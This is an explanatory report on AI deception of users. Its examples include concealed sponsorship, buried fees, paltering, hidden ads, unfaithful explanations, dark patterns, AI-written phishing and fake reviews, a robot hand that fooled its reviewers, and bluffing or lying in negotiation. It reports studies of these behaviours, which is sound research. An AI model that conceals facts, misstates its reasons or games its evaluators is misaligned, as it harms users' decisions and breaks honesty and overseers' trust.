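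Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When these models brought up the sponsored flight, they concealed the sponsorship 72% of the time. Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In this test, the user asked for a recommendation and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time without the table request and 1.0% of the time with it.

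A table probably helps because a missing price leaves a visible gap. But it has only the columns that the user asks for or the model adds. A borrower who asks for a table of interest rates will still miss the fee, which a table of total repayments would include.

Researchers rarely test for omissions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* surveyed 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that all test for fabricated content but only 18% test for omission. To test for an omission, someone has to specify what the answer should have contained. This is easy for a question about a flight, where the price plainly matters, but experts may disagree about which facts a short answer about pensions or medical treatment needs.

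### Burying a fact in volume

An AI system can mention a decisive fact, such as a fee, in an answer so long that most readers miss it. This is harder to object to than an omission, because the provider can point to the sentence that mentions the fee. It is also hard for the user to notice, since a long answer looks thorough.

The damage depends on how many readers miss the fact. If a share *q* of borrowers overlook the fee and choose A, the average decision loss is 300 × *q* euros. In an invented example where 60% of borrowers overlook a fee in the ninth paragraph, the average loss across all borrowers is 180 euros, compared with 300 euros if the assistant never mentions the fee. A company could measure *q* by testing different layouts, and would then know how well its disclosure works.

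There is little direct evidence on burying, but one experiment measured how unevenly chatbots distribute their words. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to persuade people to choose these books, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It often described the unsponsored books flatly and gave little reason to read them.

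People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this gap was larger. The chatbot adapted its wording to each conversation, so the correlation doesn't prove that the thin descriptions caused the choice. The chatbot also didn't hide an important fact inside a long answer, as in the loan example. The experiment still shows that a system can make an option hard to assess by writing very little about it. A reader who sees only a dull description can't tell whether the book is dull or the chatbot made it seem that way.

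### Answering vaguely

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models and measured four forms of it. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers used to avoid a firm statement, as when a seller says a product "may" help in "some" cases. Paltering is the use of selected truths to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

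In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a shopping assistant had information about the features of several products, while the customer could see only the prices and had to ask about the rest. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. Here, it rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. After training, both satisfaction and all four forms of bullshit increased. The researchers then estimated how each form affected the value customers got from their choices, where a negative number means a worse choice.

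| Form | Reported rise in frequency after training | Effect on the customer's choice before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

After training, vague wording became more common but did little measurable damage. Paltering, which means giving a clear but selective answer, did the most. This may be because customers can tell when a vague answer leaves their question open and ask again, but have no reason to do so when the answer seems clear. If so, vagueness mainly harms people who mistake it for reassurance.

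The training results come from small Llama models that are now several generations old. Human raters agreed only weakly about which answers contained bullshit, although the language model that Liang and colleagues used as a judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time. In separate tests, asking models to reason step by step before answering didn't solve the problem, and GPT-4o-mini produced more empty rhetoric and paltering when it reasoned this way.

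Weasel words were the most common of the four forms in political answers, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them in 36% of responses to questions of opinion and GPT-4o-mini in 83%. Vague wording can be honest, since "some economists" may be as precise as the evidence permits. It is dishonest when it hides a gap in the user's knowledge instead of revealing it. If an assistant doesn't know whether A charges a fee, it can say so and suggest asking for the total repayment. But if it knows the fee is 500 euros and says only that "some charges may apply", the borrower has to guess a number the assistant could have given.

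### Hiding why a recommendation was made

People trust a recommendation more when it seems impartial. If a borrower knew that the recommended lender pays the comparison site a commission, they might read the terms themselves. Undisclosed advertising removes that reason to check, and the answer may look exactly like impartial advice.

Salvi and colleagues tested how often people notice that a system is promoting sponsored products. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot, and the researchers varied how the system promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

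| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

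A fifth of the books were sponsored, so random choice would have produced about 20% in the first column. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. Those who noticed it identified the promoted books with 80.1% accuracy. Most people missed the promotion because they never suspected it, not because the promoted books were hard to identify.

The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% when labels were added was not statistically significant. The low detection score in the labelled version may understate how many people read the labels, because someone can see that a book is sponsored without concluding that the chatbot is biased. Salvi and colleagues suggested something similar. Users can learn from a label that someone has paid, but they still have to work out how the payment affected the advice.

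An earlier experiment blended advertisements into the answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for writing, planning and other everyday tasks. Some received no advertising, others received unlabelled product placements, and the rest received placements with a "Sponsored" button that opened a notice. Even with the disclosure, 49.15% noticed no ads. Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who received advertising noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the advertising links were references and trusted the answers more because of them.

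Participants rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and more people asked the chatbot to stop promoting products than clicked. A useful disclosure may therefore need to be part of the conversation, so that a user who asks "Is this an ad?" gets a true answer.

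ChatGPT currently keeps its advertising apart from its answers. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) described a sponsored section beneath the answer with the advertiser's name, logo and link. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans see no ads. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a US test of visual ads beside generated images and said it would label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the images (RTTNews, *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation*, 2026). OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

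The experiments with blended advertising therefore test a design that OpenAI says it doesn't use. Separate ads are easier to recognise, but users can't verify OpenAI's promise about the answers, because they see only one answer at a time and can't compare it with another. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model helps select ads by interpreting what the user wants over several messages. Users can't tell from the word "sponsored" that an ad may depend on something they wrote earlier in the conversation.

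### Asking the system for its reasons

A suspicious borrower can ask why the assistant recommended A. The assistant may reply that A has the lower interest rate, which is true but may not be why it recommended A. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is not a record of the computation behind the answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* attributes the mismatch between explanation and computation to training that rewarded plausible explanations over accurate ones.

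Researchers can test an explanation by changing one factor, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that factor. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. This pattern made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, even when A was wrong. The models justified choosing A on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. These were early models, but the result shows that a fluent explanation can leave out the factor that changed the answer.

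In an early version of their test, Maier and colleagues let the judge read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, and the judge recorded concealed sponsorship in only 3% of cases. The reasoning repeated the list of sponsors from the instructions, so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, even though a customer would have seen only the answer. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the judge recorded much higher rates of concealment.

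A model's reasoning may mention a motive that its answer leaves out, but this doesn't prove that the model is hiding the motive. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) studied business recommendations in a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus for reaching an income target. In one trial, the forecast was $30,000 below the target. In its reasoning, the model noted the bonus and calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. It then added that the assessment must be objective. The recipient of the recommendation would not see this reasoning. But models could also mention the bonus openly and present it as a good business reason, and according to the paper, its tests do not establish that a model recognised a conflict of interest and then suppressed it.

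### When an omission becomes deception

Every summary leaves something out, and listing every clause of a loan agreement would make an important fee hard to find. An omission becomes deceptive when the missing fact is material, the user relies on the answer to supply it, and the provider or someone it serves benefits from the resulting false belief.

A fact is material if knowing it could change the decision. If lender A costs 600 euros plus a fee and lender B costs 800 euros, A is cheaper only when the fee is below 200 euros. Leaving out a 150-euro fee makes the saving look larger than it is but still leads the borrower to the cheaper loan, while leaving out a 500-euro fee leads them to the more expensive one. The 150-euro fee would be material to someone deciding whether to borrow at all, so materiality depends on what the user is trying to decide.

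Whether a user relies on the assistant for a fact depends on what they asked and what else they can see. A borrower who asks which loan is cheaper overall relies on the assistant to count the fee. If the borrower asks only which interest rate is lower, naming the loan with the lower rate is a complete answer, though a good assistant would still mention the fee. If the fee appears in large type beside the chat window, leaving it out is unlikely to create a false belief.

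The benefit has to come from the false belief. A site that leaves out the fee to keep its answers short gains nothing from the borrower's mistake, because a short answer that gave the total repayment would serve it just as well. A site that earns a commission from A does gain from the mistake, because the borrower wrongly thinks A is cheaper. This condition separates careless summarising from deception, although the borrower loses 300 euros in both cases.

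Claude 4.5 Opus in the flight experiment is a harder case. It almost never disclosed the sponsorship, but it always gave the price and almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. The user relied on the assistant and the company stood to gain, but the sponsorship may not have been material, because the user could see that the sponsored flight cost more. However, knowing about the sponsorship might have helped the user understand why the assistant raised another flight at all. Wu and colleagues argued that concealing sponsorship could break US rules on deceptive advertising, whatever else the assistant discloses. Still, concealing the sponsorship is a weaker case of deception than hiding the price.

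### Telling concealment from error

A single misleading answer seldom reveals its cause, as with the chatbot that misstated the washing machine's breakdown risk. *From Hallucination to Scheming* gives the example of a model that overstates the clinical evidence for a supplement. The model may be hallucinating, which means producing a plausible sentence because it lacks accurate information. It may also be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or pursuing an objective such as keeping the user engaged.

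Liang and colleagues designed a measure, the Bullshit Index, that separates some of these causes. For a series of statements, they estimated how probable the model internally rated each statement to be, and recorded whether the model asserted it. If *r* is the correlation between the two, then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|.

If a model asserts what it rates as probable and denies what it rates as improbable, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. This holds even if its ratings are wrong, in which case its false assertions are honest errors. If it systematically asserts the opposite of its ratings, the index is also near 0, but *r* is near −1, which indicates lying. If its assertions bear no relation to its ratings, *r* is near 0 and the index is near 1, which indicates indifference to the truth.

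Training for customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. The models had not become much worse at judging which features a product had, but their answers followed those judgements less closely. When the product data showed that a feature the customer wanted was missing, the share of answers claiming it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the data didn't show whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

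The index can't detect a pure omission, because an assistant that never mentions the fee makes no assertion to compare with its internal rating. A better test for omissions is to change the incentive and keep everything else the same. An investigator could ask the loan question many times with A paying the commission and many times with no commission. The commission is the likely cause if the assistant omits the fee mainly when A pays, whereas equal rates of omission would suggest poor data or a habit of brevity. The book experiment included a similar comparison. Chatbots with no instruction to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way, and the gap in length appeared once they had something to promote.

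Ordinary users can't run such tests, which limits what their reports can establish. In the ChatGPT survey by Zhan and colleagues, the most common complaints were over-simplified answers and outdated information. Users met such answers most often when they used ChatGPT for research, and they held developers and hosting platforms more responsible than users. Neither complaint identifies a cause. An over-simplified answer may be a fair summary, or it may leave out the fact the user most needed. An old interest rate is an error if the assistant has no newer one, but the provider is concealing the increase if it knows the rate has risen and keeps showing the old one to attract borrowers.

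## How can an AI system trick a user with false signals?

An AI system tricks a user by adding a misleading cue, whereas the answer in the loan example misled the borrower by leaving out a fee. A reasonable person infers something false from the cue, and the system then offers a step that makes sense only if the inference is correct. For example, a countdown clock above a "Book now" button falsely implies that the price is about to rise. Someone who presses the button may be reasoning well from false evidence.

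### Predicting what people will conclude

A performer who stages a false situation has to predict how an audience will interpret it. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) studies how stage magicians do this. The same three researchers also co-wrote the survey that the five categories come from.

In their account, every trick has a method, which the magician hides, and an effect, which the audience comes to believe. In one card trick, the magician seems to shuffle face-up cards into face-down ones, then cuts the pack a few times so that people glimpse cards facing both ways and conclude that the pack is thoroughly mixed. Such glimpses, known as convincers, work best when they look accidental, because they then seem like independent evidence. In another trick, the magician tosses and catches a ball twice, then pretends to toss it a third time. Most people report seeing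 the ball leave his hand on the fake throw.

Magicians need no personal details about their audience for this, and the audience draws the intended conclusion even though it expects to be fooled. Masters and colleagues wanted a computer to make the same predictions. They started from goal recognition, the branch of AI that infers what an agent is trying to do from its actions. A standard program gives each possible goal a probability proportional to

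prior × e^(−β × extra cost).

The prior is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The extra cost measures how far the observed actions depart from the most efficient route to that goal, and β sets how sharply the program penalises a detour. Masters and colleagues altered the program to predict what a person would believe, whether or not the belief is correct. Their version processes one event at a time, gives more weight to striking events, drops old ones, and uses each conclusion as the prior for the next. Its confidence rises when events seem to confirm its last conclusion.

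In one worked example, a player in a board game lays a false trail. After two turns, the standard program gave its highest probability, 21%, to the player's real goal, while the altered program gave 30% to the false one, as the player intended. These figures come from a calculation for a single game, and the model had not yet undergone formal experiments. According to this work, a system needs a good model of what people notice, remember and expect in order to trick them reliably.

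### False scarcity and false deadlines

Suppose a traveller has found a hotel room and can either book it now or wait a day to compare others. With invented figures, comparing saves 20 euros on average, but if the room goes in the meantime, the traveller loses 100 euros. If *p* is the risk that the room goes, then waiting, compared with booking now, is worth

20 − 100 × *p* euros.

At the true risk of 2%, waiting is worth 18 euros. The booking site's assistant says that only two rooms are left, when the hotel has dozens. The traveller infers a 50% risk, at which waiting would cost 30 euros on average, and books at once. The decision loss is the 18 euros the traveller gave up by not waiting.

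The same notice would help the traveller if it were true. If the risk really were 50%, booking immediately would save 30 euros on average. A traveller who has learned to ignore all such notices will therefore lose money when one is true.

Waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of 20%, and one notice may not raise the traveller's estimate that far. Suppose the traveller thinks a "two rooms left" notice is seven times as likely to appear when the room is about to go as when it isn't. The notice multiplies the odds by seven, so a 2% risk (1 to 49) becomes 12.5% (1 to 7), and the traveller still waits. Then a message says another guest has just booked. If the traveller treats it as equally strong and independent evidence, the risk rises to 50% (1 to 1), and the traveller books.

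The second message works as a convincer because it seems to come from another customer's behaviour rather than from the seller. If the site shows both messages regardless of how full the hotel is, neither is evidence about availability, and the estimate should have stayed at 2%.

*Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) describes a common version of this trick aimed at one shopper. The site learns which item the shopper is viewing and announces a limited-time sale on it. The price is accurate, but the deadline is false because the price is always available. The shopper stops comparing, which costs nothing if the item was the best buy anyway but may cost a lot if it wasn't.

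### Shop pages that AI systems write

An online shop can end up with such cues even if its developers never asked for them, because many developers now use language models to write web pages. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write code for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a banner with current deals. People with a background in interaction design then checked all 1,080 results for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

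Chen and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of the components, including all 72 deal banners. The figure was 52.5% even when the instructions mentioned no business goal. Telling the models to maximise sales and similar measures raised it by 15.8 percentage points. Instructions that put users' interests first lowered it by only 5.8 points, though instructions based on human values worked better in a follow-up test with 216 components. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues, in which 20 people used ChatGPT to make shop pages and every page contained a dark pattern.

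Most of these designs influenced users without false signals. The largest group, 63.2% of all instances, steered users through the look of the page or left out information such as a privacy policy. A bright red button may hurry people, but it doesn't make them believe anything untrue. The models reproduced the pushy look of online shops more than their claims about stock and demand. Only 14.0% of instances used social pressure, fear of loss and similar appeals, compared with 91.0% of the dark patterns in an earlier study of shopping sites designed by people. Those sites used far more low-stock messages and reports of other customers' activity.

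Some of the models' explanations did refer to urgency. According to one, red could "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". Such explanations do not reliably record how a model reached its output, but they show that the models associate an ordinary request for a shop page with hurrying the customer. A model without access to sales data also cannot determine when an offer ends, so any deadline it adds to a banner is invented, and becomes a false signal once the shop publishes the page unchanged.

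### Invented reviews

People read reviews because a reviewer seems to have tried the product and to gain nothing from the sale. A fake review is false evidence of both. Several fake reviews also create a false consensus, because a shopper who reads ten reviews thinks ten people agree, when one program may have written them all.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether readers can tell fake reviews written by a language model from real ones. They recruited 300 adults in the United Kingdom and used 25 reviews from Amazon and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants classified the reviews correctly 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Language models did no better. Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and more easily fooled by fake negative ones, which can put shoppers off a good product.

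The experiment tested whether people could recognize fake reviews and didn't measure what they bought. Participants judged only the text, whereas a shopping site can also check whether the reviewer bought the product. Meng and colleagues consider that check the only dependable safeguard. They cite a 2023 British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. That estimate includes reviews written by people, so it isn't an estimate of AI-written reviews alone.

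### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can give false signals in its replies as well as on a page. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of dark patterns in chatbots, gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and used other language models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained the pattern in question, ranging from 30% to 61% across models.

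The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", which here means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it for the user. The altered text gives the user a false signal about what the original said. The other five categories were favouring the developer's own products, fostering a sense of friendship to retain users, agreeing dishonestly with the user, posing as a person, and producing harmful content. None covers false urgency, scarcity or reviews.

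The 48% also doesn't measure how often these patterns appear in everyday conversations, because the prompts were designed to bring them out and developers have since replaced the models. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) is a newer set of 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with a safe and an unsafe reply for each example. Benchmarks like these assess what a model writes, but they can't show whether anyone would act on it.

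An experiment by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, measured what people chose. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to use dark patterns at set points. At one point, the chatbot warmly described a hotel as "a boutique gem" and gave a nearby alternative one plain sentence. The favoured hotel had lower ratings and cost more, and participants could look up both. At another point, the chatbot in effect invented its own review by claiming a personal memory, such as the smell of the bread, before making a suggestion.

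Participants who received no help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A separate program warned another group whenever it detected a dark pattern, which lowered the rate to 53.7%. When people had to write a response to each warning before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. Every group encountered the dark patterns, so the experiment can't show how many participants would have made the same choices without them.

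Participants could flag messages they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% of them never flagged one correctly. The claims of personal experience attracted the most flags, at 14.0%, yet people still accepted the suggestions that followed 73.3% of the time. Timely warnings changed people's choices but did not make them noticeably better at identifying the tricks, so testing how well users recognise dark patterns may be a poor way to measure how well a safeguard protects them.

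### Bait and switch

In a bait and switch, the false cue is an attractive offer that the seller does not intend to honour. Suppose an assistant advertises a room at 80 euros. After the traveller has entered names, dates and preferences, it says that the room has just been booked and offers a similar one at 110. A competitor sells the same kind of room for 95 euros, but the traveller would pay up to 20 euros to avoid starting again. Switching would save only 15 euros, so taking the room at 110 is now the better choice.

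The traveller knows the true price when they pay, and decides correctly. But the false offer has already led them to spend their effort on the wrong site. If they had gone to the competitor at the start, they would have spent 95 euros plus the same 20 euros of effort, or 115 in total, instead of 130. The decision loss is 15 euros, and displaying the true price before payment does not prevent it.

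There is little direct evidence of chatbots doing this to customers. In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, models promoted a more expensive flight, but the one the user had asked for was still available. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested a related fraud, in which a marketplace seller takes advance payment for goods that never arrive. It mainly found that a plain description of the scam was enough to get language models to play the seller. Models also played the buyers, so the test shows what a model will do when a fraudster instructs it, but not whether people would pay.

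### Messages that seem to continue a real transaction

After booking, the traveller receives two genuine emails about the stay. A third, apparently also from the hotel, asks them to confirm their card details through a link. The false cue is that this email belongs to the booking. A traveller who believes this treats the link as another step in a purchase they have already decided on, rather than as a new decision. The genuine emails have the same effect as the magician's first two throws of the ball.

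This is a form of phishing, in which criminals send legitimate-looking messages to obtain passwords, money or access. A cloned voice on the phone can serve the same purpose. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. Researchers have repeatedly compared phishing emails written by AI systems and by people, usually by counting how many recipients click a harmless link.

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, on Schneier on Security, describes an early test in which GPT-4 did much worse than human specialists at phishing. The gap had closed in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The largest comparison of tailored emails is *A Large-Scale Study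 of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), which tested university staff as part of the university's security training.

| Study | Participants | AI alone | People alone | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | 112 | 37% | 74% | 62% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, tailored emails | 7,741, including those sent generic emails | 10.0% | 24.2% | not tested |

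In the study by Heiding and colleagues, only 12% of a control group clicked on arbitrary phishing emails. The difference between 12% and 54% is large, but the claim that AI matched the experts is less certain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

Czybik and colleagues had far more participants, and in their study the human-written emails clearly did better, although only 100 people were sent one. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. Tailoring by AI appeared to almost triple the rate, at a cost of about three US cents per email. Part of the increase may be due to who received the tailored emails, since they went to people with public information about them online. When the researchers grouped recipients of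 generic emails by how much of this information existed, some groups had click rates as high as 7.6%.

The overall rates may have been low partly because the staff had received a training message one to three weeks before the phishing emails, telling them to delete suspicious emails, and partly because the study used models that anyone can run on their own hardware. On the other hand, the university had let the emails through its spam filter. The percentages also count only clicks, so they don't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password or pay.

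The emails did not seem to depend on urgency. Recipients of the tailored AI emails reported little pressure to click, though only 19 people in the whole study completed the survey. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) suggests the same. Its participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the ones they distrusted most were mainly scare messages, romantic approaches and offers of a favour in return for something. A false signal that makes a request look routine may therefore work better than one that makes it look like an emergency.

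### Personalisation and repeated testing

The same false cue doesn't change everyone's decision. In the hotel example, the traveller who stood to lose 100 euros would book only if the risk seemed higher than 20%. Someone attending a wedding next door might lose 200 euros if the room were taken. Waiting is then worth 20 − 200 × *p* euros, so they would book at any risk above 10%. The "two rooms left" notice, which raised the estimate to 12.5%, is enough to change their decision without a second message. A site that knows why people are travelling could show false notices only to those whose decisions they would change.

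There is fairly good evidence that personal details make false messages more credible, but the effects are modest. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail. The lowest level named only the workplace, and the highest also included the person's duties, a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of someone saying they would click by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, the odds roughly doubled (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Participants knew that the emails were simulated, so these are stated intentions rather than real clicks.

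More detail can also backfire. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use. Czybik and colleagues found that staff with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for staff with the least public information. Emails to the first group kept fewer recognisable details because the models paraphrased long profiles inaccurately. Models may make fewer of these errors as they improve, but the first group may also have clicked less because people with a large public profile are more careful.

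A company can also improve its cues by repeatedly testing different messages and keeping the one that sells most. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) cites an online shopping system that chose between urgency, value, popularity and novelty for each user, based partly on their past responses. This reportedly raised clicks by 12.5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 8.3%. The figures are second-hand and don't separate true messages from false ones, so they are evidence that adapting an appeal to the user works, but not that false cues improve in the same way.

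An ordinary sales test would favour a false cue that increased sales. Suppose a booking site shows "two rooms left" to a random half of its visitors, whatever the true number, and bookings rise from 40 to 50 per 1,000 visitors. The test records the ten extra bookings per 1,000 visitors but not the 18 euros that each hurried traveller lost by not waiting, so the site keeps the notice.

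## When does an AI system deceive because it pays?

A booking site might show a false "two rooms left" notice and keep it because bookings rose. An AI system can come to deceive in much the same way. Its developers give it an objective, it tries different behaviours, and training or planning favours whatever scores best. If false beliefs lead people to act in ways that raise the score, deceptive behaviour will persist even though nobody programmed it.

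A system may select a deceptive action when it acts, or training may have selected it long before. During a hand, a poker program may compute that betting on weak cards is worth more than folding them. A language model may write out a plan to mislead a supplier before it sends the message. In other cases, training has rewarded a behaviour so often that the system produces it without comparing options.

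In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues describe a clear case of deception by habit. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers, who watched from one camera angle, approved of what they saw. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp even though the hand never touched the ball. The reviewers' approval reinforced this behavior, and the system had no information that anyone was watching.

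### Defining deception by behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that covers machines without assuming they have minds. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game with arrows showing which facts and decisions affect which others. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it, a system deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the system does not believe it.

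Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour to get that outcome, and so would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game, but the reasoning applies to any bluff. An army has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. The army knows whether it is strong, but its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or not attacking a strong one.

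If the opponent attacks only armies that retreat, a weak army scores 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so the army always defends. The opponent still does best by not attacking a defending army, because that army is strong nine times out of ten.

When the army is weak, all three conditions hold. The opponent falsely believes that the army is strong, because it acts as if it had seen a strong army and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if it were safe from attack whether it defended or retreated. And the army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. The opponent's decision loss is 1 point whenever the army is weak, or 0.1 points on average.

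The same test applies to the chatbot that exaggerates how often washing machines break down. Would it still exaggerate if every customer were certain to buy the warranty? If the exaggeration is a habit, the question has to be whether it would have developed in training if customers had bought the warranty whatever the chatbot told them. An investigator can answer either question by experiment, without examining the system's internal workings.

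The earlier *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. Roughly, a system has this incentive if it gains by influencing a person's decision, but could no longer gain this way if the person saw the hidden fact, and the person would then decide differently. This definition covers omissions as well as lies. It also implies that nobody has an incentive to deceive a person about a fact the person already sees, which is a reason to show a loan's total repayment next to the offer.

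Researchers can use a formal definition of deception to try to train it away. Sahbane and colleagues compared two methods. The first removed the system's ability to influence the other player during training. The system then learned to be honest in the army game, but it learned nothing in another game, where a player could score only by advising someone which of three options to bet on. The second method, called shielding, allowed influence but rejected every strategy that met the definition of deception, and it produced honest play in both games. Shielding is closer to what a shop needs, because customers want advice that affects their choices. However, it had to check every possible situation, which is easy in a toy game but may be impractical in realistic ones.

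### The arithmetic of bluffing

Poker shows how deception can follow from an objective as simple as winning money. Suppose the pot holds 100 euros and a player bets another 100. The opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. Assume that a strong hand always wins when called and a bluff always loses. If *b* is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling is worth on average

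200 × *b* − 100 × (1 − *b*) = 300 × *b* − 100 euros.

This is zero when *b* is one third. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often.

A bluff wins the 100 euros in the pot when the opponent folds and loses the 100-euro bet when the opponent calls. If *c* is the share of bets that the opponent calls, a bluff is worth

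100 × (1 − *c*) − 100 × *c* = 100 − 200 × *c* euros,

which is zero when the opponent calls half the time.

At these rates, bluffs earn nothing on average, but they make strong hands more profitable. An alert opponent would fold to every bet from a player who never bluffed, so a strong hand would win only the 100 euros in the pot. When one bet in three is a bluff and the opponent calls half of all bets, a strong hand wins 100 or 200 euros, an average of 150. A program that adjusts its play towards whatever wins most will therefore learn to bluff. Park and colleagues cite Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University that frightened professional players into folding by making a large bet without the best cards.

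An opponent who knows the odds correctly expects one bet in three to be a bluff, so they aren't deceived about the strategy. They also agreed to play a game that allows bluffing. A customer hasn't agreed to be bluffed and may assume that a shop's assistant is telling the truth. Such a customer rarely challenges what the assistant says, like a poker player who rarely calls. If an opponent calls only 10% of bets, each bluff earns 80 euros on average, and the most profitable strategy is to bluff at every opportunity.

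### False floors and invented offers

In a negotiation, each side knows its own limit but not the other's. Suppose a seller's AI agent would accept 700 euros for a used bicycle, and the buyer would pay up to 1,000. If both reveal their limits and split the difference, the price is 850 euros and each side gains 150. If the agent claims that it can't go below 900 and the buyer believes it, splitting the difference gives 950, so the lie transfers 100 euros from the buyer to the seller.

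If the buyer values the bicycle at only 800 euros, the same lie prevents a sale, because the buyer won't pay the false floor of 900. An honest agent would have sold it for 750, leaving each side 50 euros better off.

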